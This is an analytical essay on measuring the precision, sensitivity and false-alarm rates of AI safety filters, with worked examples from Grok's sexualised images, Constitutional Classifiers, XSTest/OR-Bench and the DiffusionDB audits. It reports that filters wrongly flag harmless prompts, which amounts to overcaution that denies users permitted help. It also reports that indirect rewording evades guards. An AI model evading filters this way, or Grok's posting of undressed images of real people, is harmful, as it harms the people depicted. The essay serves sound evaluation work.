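Some companies publish a count without a denominator. McDowell (2026), in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, reports that Runway, which makes video generators, sent 516 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2025, after staff reviewed the flagged content. Without the total number of uploads and requests, nobody can calculate a prevalence from this count.

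### When most requests are sexual

Harmful prompts are not always rare. In late December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Three groups measured how many of its images were sexual.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European organisation AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google Gemini model to label 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 53 percent showed someone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini. For *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate used an AI classifier on a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It counted 65 percent as sexualised, a category that included swimwear. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized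 Images*, written for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent were sexualised images of women.

Classification errors also affect these shares, but much less than they affect the shares of rare harms. The center reports an F1 of 95 percent for its classifier. If it did equally well on the sample, the true share was between 59 percent (if all the errors were false alarms) and 72 percent (if all were misses).

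The next table applies the example filter to streams with these shares of harmful requests.

| Harm and measured share | Precision |
|---|---|
| Sexualised images of anyone, 65% | 97% |
| People in minimal clothing, 53% | 96% |
| Sexualised images of women, 41% | 93% |
| Sexualised images of children, 0.5% | 9% |

The last row comes from the same random sample as the first. The center found 101 images in that sample that appeared to sexualise children. With the same error rates, a filter for sexual content would have been right in nearly all of its alarms, while a filter only for sexualised children would have been wrong in more than nine out of ten.

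Misses are the bigger problem when harmful prompts are common. At 65 percent prevalence, the example filter would let through 32,500 harmful prompts and raise 17,500 false alarms for every million prompts. About one in eleven of the prompts it passed would be harmful, compared with one in 19,000 in the original example.

The table treats shares of images as shares of prompts. The two differ because a request that Grok refused left no image, and the center didn't examine the prompts. The base rate also depends on whether a filter screens only image requests or every message mentioning Grok. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of those messages asked for an image. If every such request produced one, requests for people in minimal clothing made up at least 13 percent of the messages, and a filter that screened every message would have a precision of at least 74 percent.

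The share also did not last. Conger and colleagues report that Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before the surge and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. X then limited image generation to paying users. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10 percent by 13–14 January. At a share of 10 percent, the example filter's precision would be 68 percent. Around the same time, X announced that it would no longer let users ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, so requests that had been permitted became violations.

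### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

A deployer without labelled traffic still has the flag rate, which is the denominator of the precision formula:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

flag rate = false-alarm rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

and therefore:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

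Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. It subtracts the flags expected if every prompt were harmless, then scales up the rest to account for harmful prompts the filter missed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when one AI model grades another's answers.

Suppose a filter with a sensitivity of 95 percent flags 1.2 percent of prompts. The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate one assumes:

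| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.42% | 34% |
| 1.0% | 0.21% | 17% |
| 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5% | −0.32% | impossible |

Raising the assumed false-alarm rate by 0.4 percentage points lowers the estimate from one harmful prompt in 235 to none. Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 95 to 80 percent raises the estimate in the second row only from 0.21 to 0.25 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) similarly concludes that when AI models label content and violations are rare, most of the error in the measured prevalence comes from the labeller's false-alarm rate.

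The negative value in the last row means that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed flag rate at any prevalence (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). The error rates may have been measured badly, or they may not apply to this traffic. Sampling error can also push an estimate slightly below zero when harm is very rare.

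Edwards and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty in the estimated prevalence. Suppose the deployer measured the 1 percent false-alarm rate on 10,000 harmless prompts, of which the filter flagged 100. Even with millions of prompts in the logs and a precisely known sensitivity, the 95 percent confidence interval for the prevalence would run from about 0.01 to 0.42 percent. To reduce the standard error to one tenth of the estimate, the deployer would need about 250,000 harmless test prompts.

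Medical researchers face this problem with much smaller samples. In the example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3 percent) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the study that checked the test included only 32 women without HIV. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* describes a similar case, an early antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California. One reanalysis estimated that between 0 and 2.1 percent of people had antibodies. The test's estimated specificity was 99.5 percent but could plausibly have been as low as 98.8 percent.

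The sensitivity must also refer to the same unit as the flag rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that checks conversations with agents handling transactions. The judge caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect, but the correction requires the share of defective turns that it catches, so the paper treats its corrected figures, three to six times the flag rate, as rough illustrations. A low flag rate is evidence that harm is rare only if the filter can detect the harm. In one test the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the prevalence from that result.

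### The flag rate as a ceiling on false alarms

Although the flag rate alone can't establish the prevalence, it does limit the false-alarm rate. In the second form of the equation, the flag rate equals the false-alarm rate plus a term that can't be negative, provided the filter flags harmful prompts at least as often as harmless ones. So:

false-alarm rate ≤ flag rate

A deployer can put an upper limit on a filter's false-alarm rate without labeling any prompts. If a filter flags 1.2 percent of production traffic, it flags at most 1.2 percent of the harmless prompts in that traffic. An accuracy of 95 percent on a balanced test set only guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 10 percent. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ flag 0.05 percent of production traffic, so their false-alarm rate there is at most 0.05 percent.

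When harmful prompts are rare, the flag rate is a ceiling close to the true false-alarm rate. In the running example, the flag rate is 5.09 percent and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent. If 65 percent of prompts were harmful, the same filter would flag 63.5 percent of all prompts, and the ceiling would be useless.

*Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applies this reasoning to mass testing in Slovakia. The researchers assumed that every positive result might be false and calculated an upper confidence limit for the positive rate in each of 79 counties. They used the lowest limit, which came from counties with little disease, as the upper limit on the test's overall false positive rate.

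A deployer can likewise use the days, languages or customers with the lowest flag rates to set an upper limit on the filter's false-alarm rate, but should be careful about applying that limit to other traffic. A filter's false-alarm rate can vary far more between coding questions and crime fiction than a swab test's does between counties. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation model flagged 0.01 percent of the instructions in Alpaca, a collection that a language model wrote, but 6.05 percent of user messages in WildChat. Its false-alarm rate was therefore at most about 0.01 percent on Alpaca, but could have been as high as 6.05 percent on WildChat.

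A deployer can also use the flag rate to check a vendor's claim. Suppose the vendor measured a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, but the filter flags 1.2 percent of the deployer's prompts. If both rates held in production, the prevalence would be about 1.16 percent, and about 92 of every 100 flagged prompts would be harmful. The deployer can test this by reading a random sample of a hundred flagged prompts. If most are harmless, the filter's false-alarm rate on this traffic is well above the vendor's 0.1 percent.

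## Why false-alarm rates measured on test sets change in use

A filter can have a far higher false-alarm rate on a deployer's traffic than its vendor measured, even if the vendor tested the same software carefully. The calculations so far have mostly varied the prevalence of harmful prompts while keeping sensitivity and the false-alarm rate fixed. In practice, both rates depend on which harmful and harmless prompts the filter receives.

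### Ordinary and hard harmless prompts

Hard benign prompts are the harmless lookalikes described earlier, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A filter is much more likely to flag them than ordinary prompts, and its false-alarm rate is an average over the two kinds:

false-alarm rate = (1 − h) × rate on ordinary prompts + h × rate on hard benign prompts

The share of harmless prompts that are hard is h. Suppose a filter flags 0.1 percent of ordinary prompts and 20 percent of hard ones. In a general chatbot, h might be 1 percent, and at a clinic whose staff ask about overdoses, wounds and sexual health, it might be 20 percent. The table assumes a sensitivity of 95 percent and one harmful prompt in a thousand.

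| Hard share of harmless prompts | False-alarm rate | Share of false alarms from hard prompts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | none | 49% |
| 1% (general chatbot) | 0.3% | 67% | 24% |
| 20% (clinic) | 4.1% | 98% | 2.3% |

If the vendor measured a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent on general traffic and the clinic used that rate in the precision formula, the clinic would expect about one alarm in four to be correct, when in fact only one in 44 would be.

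If each person sends 20 harmless prompts a week and false alarms are independent, about 6 percent of the chatbot's users get at least one false alarm in a week, compared with 57 percent of the clinic's staff.

### The spectrum effect in medical tests

A standard premise in medical statistics is that sensitivity and specificity are properties of the test, and that only the predictive values depend on how common the disease is. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls the two rates "inherently stable measures of test performance", though it notes in brackets that study design and population can make them vary. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* finds the same assumption in the work of Ledley and Lusted, two pioneers of Bayesian diagnosis, and gives two reasons why it is false: most tests divide a continuous trait into "positive" and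 "negative", and some populations have more severe disease than others.

In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) use the term "spectrum effect" for variation in a test's performance between groups of people. They credit Ransohoff and Feinstein with first describing it in 1978.

Their explanation starts with a trait such as blood sugar, where diabetes means a true value above some cutoff. Every measurement contains some error, so a person whose true value is far from the cutoff still gets the right result, but a person close to it can easily get the wrong one. The test therefore makes most of its mistakes on borderline people, and its error rates depend on how many of the people tested are borderline.

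In a hypothetical example, a family doctor finds two studies of a test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent each. The second tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. If 10 percent of the doctor's patients with cold symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78 percent chance of infection by the first study's rates and 50 percent by the second's. The doctor used the correct prevalence both times, but the first study made the test look better because orthopaedic patients are easy to tell apart from patients with infected throats.

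The effect also occurs in real tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease. In the study, a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in people with lower blood pressure but by only 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure.

*Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013) reports a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in eight of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where disease was more common. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which covers 6,909 studies, reports the same pattern for specificity, along with higher sensitivity at higher prevalence.

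Deployers usually move a filter from a test set full of harmful prompts to traffic with very few. They can't assume by analogy that the false-alarm rate will fall, because prevalence isn't what causes the errors. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20 percent of people were ill. The test had a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 95 percent in one population, and 98 and 99 percent in the other, which had fewer borderline people.

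A filter's false-alarm rate on a test set can be lower or higher than its rate in use. The photo captions in the AEIOU test are probably easier to classify than real traffic, while the harmless prompts in XSTest are much harder.

A change in a filter's sensitivity and false-alarm rate doesn't always change its precision. If both rates halve when the filter moves to new traffic, its precision stays the same, although it misses many more harmful prompts. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve "spectrum bias" for cases where the likelihood ratio also changes.

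### Chemistry questions and Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The clinic's figures are invented, but Anthropic has measured a similar gap. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a pair of classifiers that block information about chemical weapons. One reads the user's input and the other reads the model's reply as it appears. The researchers tested the pair on several kinds of material:

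| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai | refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| 1,000 chemistry-related WildChat queries | classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model had not refused |
| MMLU–Chemistry | 1.50% false alarms |
| GPQA–Chemistry | 26.05% false alarms |

MMLU is a collection of exam questions, including chemistry at school and college level. GPQA consists of questions that experts wrote to be difficult even for skilled people outside the field. The classifiers raised false alarms about 17 times as often on GPQA as on MMLU, although neither set contains requests for help with a weapon.

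The rows are not strictly comparable. The first two count only refusals beyond those the model would have made anyway, and a few of these additional refusals may have been justified. All four include blocks by the classifier that reads replies, so a prompt filter alone could have lower rates. But these differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.38 and 26 percent.

A small change in the mix of harmless conversations would greatly change the overall false-alarm rate. If 1.5 percent of them were like the GPQA questions and the rest were like average Claude.ai traffic, false alarms would be twice as common as on average traffic alone. In a university chemistry department, the share of such questions could be far higher.

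Sharma and colleagues had set the thresholds to keep false alarms within fixed limits on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models often refuse. The false-alarm rate was still high on the chemistry questions in GPQA, which they attribute mainly to the classifiers' limited ability to handle difficult chemistry. Among equally robust classifiers, larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms on both sets of questions. Better models may therefore narrow the gap, but a deployer still needs to know its size for the filter on offer.

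### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

Researchers built XSTest and OR-Bench to measure how often AI systems refuse harmless requests, and now also use them to test filters. The harmless prompts in XSTest contain words associated with harm. OR-Bench consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and its hard subset contains prompts selected because they are especially likely to be refused. A false-alarm rate measured on either benchmark describes the hardest part of harmless traffic. In the formula above, this is the rate when h is close to 100 percent.

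In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested three free guards on 100 prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset and 100 of its more ordinary prompts (*0%, 45%, or 99%*).

| Guard | Hard benign prompts flagged | Ordinary benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 76 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

Each guard flagged five to ten times as many hard prompts as ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues call the hard prompts "a worst case and never a deployment rate". The rate on ordinary prompts isn't a deployment rate either, because those prompts also come from a benchmark about refusals rather than from live traffic. The samples are also small, so one flag in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent.

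A rate from XSTest or OR-Bench therefore greatly overstates the false alarms to expect on an average chatbot. But some people send mostly hard benign prompts, such as a security engineer asking how malware works, a crime novelist plotting a fictional murder, or a moderator pasting in abusive posts to have them summarised. For them, the rate on hard benign prompts may be about right, and the average rate would be far too low. A deployer can estimate h by reading a few hundred harmless prompts from its own users, then use it to combine the two rates.

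The choice between filters can depend on h. In the September 2026 study *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne retrained a free guard, Qwen3Guard, on several mixtures of data. After each retraining, Karne set the threshold so that the guard flagged 1 percent of 10,000 WildChat prompts. Karne trained one version on 450 harmful requests and 1,350 ordinary chats.

| Guard | False alarms on 2,000 other WildChat prompts | False alarms on XSTest |
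|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Retrained version | 0.6% | 13.7% |

The retrained guard raises fewer false alarms than the original on ordinary prompts but many more on hard ones like those in XSTest. It raises fewer overall only if such hard prompts make up less than about 6 percent of harmless prompts. According to Karne, none of the harmless training examples contained words associated with harm, so the guard learned to treat the words themselves as a warning sign.

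The original guard flagged only one of the 250 XSTest prompts, a lower rate than on ordinary chats, so a prompt that is hard for one filter can be easy for another. XSTest and OR-Bench also test different kinds of difficulty. When Karne added 1,350 OR-Bench prompts to the retrained guard's training data as examples of harmless text, the guard's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell only from 13.7 to 9.6 percent.

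Training a guard only on hard harmless examples can also raise false alarms on ordinary prompts. In another version, all the harmless training examples came from requests containing harm-related words. That guard gave 7 to 11 percent of ordinary WildChat prompts a score close to the maximum of 1. Karne had to raise the threshold to 0.9995 to flag only 1 percent of them. At a common default such as 0.5, the false-alarm rate on everyday prompts would have been at least 7 percent, and a test with only hard benign prompts could not have revealed it.

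False-alarm rates differ even between two collections of everyday chats. Karne applied each monitor's WildChat threshold to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, after removing conversations marked as toxic from both. The monitors flagged 1 percent of the WildChat prompts but 2.0 to 3.6 percent of the LMSYS prompts. Some of the extra flags may have been correct, since toxicity labels miss some toxic conversations. If all the extra flags were false alarms and one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the precision of a filter with 95 percent sensitivity would fall from 8.7 percent to between 2.6 and 4.5 percent.

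Hard benign prompts can also distort prevalence estimates based on the flag rate. In the earlier example, a flag rate of 1.2 percent and a vendor's false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent implied a prevalence of 1.16 percent. But if the filter flags 20 percent of hard benign prompts, the same flag rate could come from traffic with 5.5 percent hard benign prompts and no harmful ones.

### Language and script

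A filter's false-alarm rate can depend as much on how people write a language as on the subject. Many Bangla speakers type it in Latin letters, often without standard spelling. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, October 2026) tested three guards on the same 2,049 prompts, 698 of them safe, in Bangla script and in romanized form. The precision columns below are calculated from the measured rates, assuming that one prompt in a thousand is unsafe.

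| Guard | False alarms, Bangla script | False alarms, romanized | Sensitivity, Bangla script | Sensitivity, romanized | Precision, Bangla script | Precision, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.0% | 19.8% | 42.7% | 48.2% | 4.1% | 0.24% |
| PolyGuard | 2.3% | 5.6% | 67.3% | 39.6% | 2.8% | 0.70% |
| IndicGuard | 10.6% | 4.7% | 69.7% | 37.1% | 0.65% | 0.78% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged the same safe prompts almost twenty times as often when they were romanized as when they were in Bangla script. If half of a product's harmless prompts were romanized and the rest were in Bangla script, its false-alarm rate would be 10.4 percent, but testing only on Bangla script would have given an estimate of 1 percent.

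IndicGuard's false-alarm rate, by contrast, fell by more than half, but its sensitivity also fell by nearly half, and its precision hardly changed. Elie and Coste would call this a spectrum effect without a spectrum bias. A deployer who tracked only precision would not notice that the guard now missed 63 percent of unsafe prompts, up from 30 percent.

The exact figures may not carry over to real users. A translation model produced the romanized text, and Kabir and colleagues did not check it by hand. Most of the safe prompts (576 of 698) are negative product reviews that templates turned into customer-service questions, so few of them are hard to recognize as safe. The researchers also counted insults, which some products would allow, as unsafe.

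Kabir and colleagues trained their own classifier on all the written forms in the study, including Bangla script, romanized text and Bangla mixed with other languages. It missed no more than 1 percent of unsafe prompts in any form. But its test prompts came from the same six sources as its training data, so it may do worse on prompts from elsewhere. A classifier trained only on Bangla script did well on that script but poorly on romanized text, so the variety in the training data probably accounts for much of the improvement.

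### Users who reword their requests

Sensitivity is also an average over harmful prompts, some easier to recognise than others. People can change that mix deliberately. If the filter blocks a request, the user may reword it, and will probably keep using whatever wording gets through.

Karne measured how much wording affects detection, using 647 harmful requests in three versions that differed in how openly they stated their aim. Two people checked a sample and agreed that nearly all the versions asked for the same thing. With thresholds fixed so that each flagged 1 percent of WildChat prompts, four text guards flagged 76 to 99 percent of the most direct versions but only 15 to 59 percent of the most indirect ones.

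Karne compared wordings at a single point in time, so the results don't show how quickly sensitivity falls in a live product, where a deployer might not notice the decline. Suppose a filter flags 98 percent of bluntly worded harmful prompts and 40 percent of indirect ones. If 5 percent of harmful prompts are indirect, its sensitivity is about 95 percent. If users adapt until half are indirect, its sensitivity falls to 69 percent.

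In a stream of a million prompts with 1,000 harmful ones and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the filter would then catch 690 harmful prompts instead of 951. The number of flags would fall by only half a percent, from 50,901 to 50,640, because nearly all flags are false alarms. Ordinary weekly variation could easily hide such a change.

Harmless users also adapt, sometimes with advice from other users, as in the case of the woman lying on grass. If many of them learn phrasing that passes the filter, the false-alarm rate will fall even though the filter hasn't improved and users are doing extra work.

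### When the precision formula holds

Bayes' theorem still holds when error rates differ between streams. The precision formula is exact for any stream if it uses that stream's own prevalence, sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The error comes from combining one stream's prevalence with another stream's error rates, as the clinic would do if it used the general chatbot's false-alarm rate.

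## Measuring and reporting performance when harmful prompts are scarce

A deployer that can't rely on a vendor's error rates has to measure the filter's error rates on its own traffic, where most prompts give no information about sensitivity. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a tester must draw about 100,000 prompts at random to collect 100 harmful ones. At ten seconds per prompt, reading them takes about 280 hours. The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure, because nearly every prompt drawn is harmless.

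### How many prompts a test needs

Even 100 harmful prompts give only a rough estimate of a filter's sensitivity. If the filter catches 95 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 89 to 98 percent, so it might miss anywhere from one harmful prompt in fifty to one in nine. A tester who drew only 10,000 random prompts would find about ten harmful ones. Catching all ten would be weak evidence of high sensitivity, because a filter with a sensitivity of 74 percent would do so about one time in 20.

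For the false-alarm rate, the best possible result is no false alarms at all. If a filter flags a share f of harmless prompts, the chance that it flags none of n random ones is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when f is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three:

upper limit on the false-alarm rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of harmless prompts, if the filter flagged none

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01 percent, a tester needs to run about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. If the filter raises one or two, the test must be larger.

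| Limit to demonstrate | Harmless prompts needed with no false alarms | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A good filter can easily fail the smallest test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.005 percent, half the limit in the last row, it has only a 22 percent chance of producing no false alarms on 30,000 harmless prompts.

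A report of zero false alarms is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless prompts were tested. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a classifier that Anthropic developed with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In tests on synthetic prompts, it identified 94.8 percent of nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. If the test included 300 harmless queries, the false-alarm rate could still have been 1 percent. Precision could then be as low as 9 percent if one query in a thousand were harmful. With 30,000 harmless queries and the same share of harmful ones, precision would be at least 90 percent, provided real queries resembled the synthetic ones.

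The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent draws. Thirty thousand prompts generated from 300 templates may provide little more information than 300 independent prompts. The same is true of harmful prompts, so the 3,903 appearances of one jailbreak prompt in WildChat are little evidence of how a filter handles other jailbreaks.

Testing a filter on 30,000 harmless prompts requires reading far fewer than 30,000. The tester can draw random prompts from live traffic, run the filter and read only the flagged ones. If the filter flags nothing, the tester has nothing to read, because the false-alarm rate can't be higher than the flag rate.

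### Searching for misses among the unflagged prompts

Precision also takes little work to measure, since a random sample of flags is enough. In the running example, the filter flags 50,900 of a million prompts. A tester who read 1,000 of those flags would find about 19 harmful prompts and estimate a precision of 1.9 percent, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.9 percent.

Sensitivity depends on the misses, and the example filter's 50 misses are spread among the 949,100 prompts it passed. A tester who read 1,000 of these would probably find no harmful prompts and might estimate the sensitivity at 100 percent. By the rule of three, however, up to 0.3 percent of the passed prompts could be harmful, or about 2,850, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 25 to 100 percent. If the tester found one harmful prompt, it would represent about 949 misses among all the passed prompts, and the estimate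 would drop to 50 percent.

Missed prompts often score just below the filter's threshold, so testers can search more efficiently by reading a larger share of the prompts there than of the lower-scoring ones. They then weight each prompt they read by one divided by its chance of selection. If they read half of the passed prompts near the threshold and one in 200 of the rest, each harmful prompt they find counts as 2 in the first group and 200 in the second.

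This reweighting corrects for the uneven sampling, but it can't make up for having read few low-scoring prompts. A single harmful prompt found among them adds 200 misses to the estimate. Users who have learned to reword their requests may well produce harmful prompts that score low.

Another way to get harmful test prompts is to reuse ones that a filter caught in the past. This takes much less work, but it leaves out the harmful prompts that earlier filters missed, so it will usually make a similar filter look more sensitive than it is.

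### The DiffusionDB audit

An early audit of real image prompts shows how much reweighting can matter. For *DIFFUSIONDB*, Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) collected 1.8 million different prompts from Stable Diffusion's official server on Discord, a chat platform. The server prohibited NSFW images, but some had got past its filter and moderators. To help other researchers remove them, the team ran every prompt through a free toxicity classifier and flagged those that scored above 0.5 for either "toxic" or "sexually explicit".

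They then labelled about 2,000 prompts by hand. Because the classifier flagged only a small share of prompts, they drew half the sample from flagged prompts and half from unflagged ones. The counts below are approximations calculated from their published rates.

| | Flagged prompts | Unflagged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by hand | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Found to be NSFW | 360 | 16 |
| Weight of each prompt | 1 | 11 |
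| NSFW after weighting | 360 | 180 |

Precision is 0.36, which the sampling doesn't affect because precision depends only on the flagged prompts. In the raw sample, the classifier appears to have caught 360 of 376 NSFW prompts, a sensitivity of 0.96. But the sample contained far too few unflagged prompts, and counting each miss as 11 to correct for this lowers the sensitivity to 0.67.

The corrected figure is uncertain because it depends on only about 16 misses. Chance could easily have produced as few as 9 or as many as 26, which would put the sensitivity between 56 and 78 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the low value may be partly due to the fixed threshold and to a difference between their definition of NSFW and the classifier's.

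The same kind of audit led to an even larger correction for an image classifier. Its estimated sensitivity fell from 0.97 to 0.30, because each missed image stood for about 80 others.

The audit also allows an estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the weight of 11 is the ratio of unflagged to flagged prompts, the text classifier flagged about 8 percent of prompts, and about 4.5 percent of all prompts were NSFW. Its false-alarm rate would then have been 5.6 percent and its accuracy 93 percent. If only one prompt in a thousand were NSFW and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 36 to 1.2 percent.

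The same sampling problem arose in 2026, when Anthropic used a model to search 133 million exchanges with contractors that took place while its biological weapons filters were off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search flagged 1,197 exchanges, about one in 111,000, and that staff read fewer than a hundred. Reading flagged exchanges can show how many of them were dangerous, but not how many dangerous exchanges the search missed. Even if staff had read 30,000 random unflagged exchanges and found none that were dangerous, as many as 13,300 dangerous ones could have remained.

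### When the labels are wrong

The calculations so far assume that labellers make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they correctly label 99 percent of harmful prompts and 99 percent of harmless ones. In a million prompts with 1,000 harmful ones, they would correctly label 990 of the harmful prompts but also label 9,990 harmless prompts as harmful, about ten for every correct "harmful" label.

A perfect filter would flag exactly the 1,000 harmful prompts. But the labellers marked 10,980 prompts as harmful, and the filter would catch only 990 of those, so its sensitivity would appear to be 9 percent. The next table compares it with the example filter, assuming that the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the filter's flags.

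| | Perfect filter, true value | Perfect filter, as measured | Example filter, true value | Example filter, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 9% | 95% | 13% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 0.001% | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 100% | 99% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The example filter has a higher measured sensitivity than the perfect one because it flags many harmless prompts, and about 500 of these are mislabelled "harmful" and so count as correct detections. On a balanced test set with the same labellers, the perfect filter's measured sensitivity would be 99 percent. Labels that are good enough for a balanced set can therefore be almost useless for measuring sensitivity on natural traffic.

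In practice, labellers and filters probably make some of the same mistakes, since hard benign prompts can mislead both. If all 9,990 wrong "harmful" labels fell on prompts that the example filter also flagged, its measured precision would be 21 percent instead of 1.9 percent.

Reweighting multiplies these mistakes. If the labellers had wrongly marked 1 percent of the harmless DiffusionDB prompts as NSFW, about 10 of the 16 apparent misses would have been labelling errors, and the classifier's sensitivity would have been about 84 percent rather than 67.

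Having a second labeller check the prompts labelled harmful can remove most of these errors with little extra work. In the example, the second labeller would read 10,980 prompts, or 1.1 percent of the total. If this labeller was also right 99 percent of the time and made mistakes unrelated to the first labeller's, only about 100 harmless prompts would still be labelled harmful. The perfect filter's measured sensitivity would then rise from 9 to 91 percent.

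Real labellers also disagree about what counts as harmful, and repeated readings can't resolve this disagreement. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes requests for harmful outputs from well-meant requests that carry a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about drug dosage. Labellers whose instructions mention only "harmful prompts" could put the second kind in either class.

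Label errors matter less when a test set contains many harmful examples. In OpenAI's adversarial test of Images 2.0, the automated grader labeled 685 of 3,112 images as policy violations. If it wrongly labeled 1 percent of the acceptable images as violations, only about 25 of the 685 would be errors.

### Labels from another model

Human labelling is too slow for millions of conversations, so companies increasingly use one model to judge another. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which Anthropic's Claude assesses its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because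 the model has already processed the conversation and only has to generate a few more words.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The 78 percent measures agreement with another model, not sensitivity to harmful conversations. If the stronger classifier flagged 1,000 conversations and only half were harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of the 1,000, which could include anywhere from 280 to all 500 of the harmful ones. The calculation would also leave out harmful conversations that both systems missed.

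The false-alarm rate has the opposite problem. If self-assessment finds a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts it as a false alarm, so the most valuable finds could raise the measured error rate. This seems a real possibility, because Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

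The figures are still useful for checking whether a method that takes less compute can stand in for one that takes more. If the stronger classifier flagged one conversation in a thousand, it would also flag about 7 percent of the conversations that self-assessment flagged. To estimate sensitivity and precision, people would need to read random samples of the conversations that both systems, only one system, and neither system flagged, and then weight the results as in the DiffusionDB audit. The sample of conversations that neither flagged would again be the hardest to make large enough.

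### OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier

OpenAI (2026) published a model card in November for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. The classifier scores images, not prompts, but measuring its performance is an extreme version of the same problem. Abuse images are rare in ordinary uploads, and possessing them is a crime in most countries, so an outside tester can't simply assemble a test set. Platforms can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but the classifier is meant to find new ones.

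The card covers an offline evaluation on stored images and an online evaluation on user uploads. For training and testing, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave OpenAI controlled access to images from past cases. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, describes the card as the first model card for a classifier of this kind. It also notes that the card explains why precision on a held-out test set can be very different from precision on real traffic.

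#### What "twice as likely" leaves open

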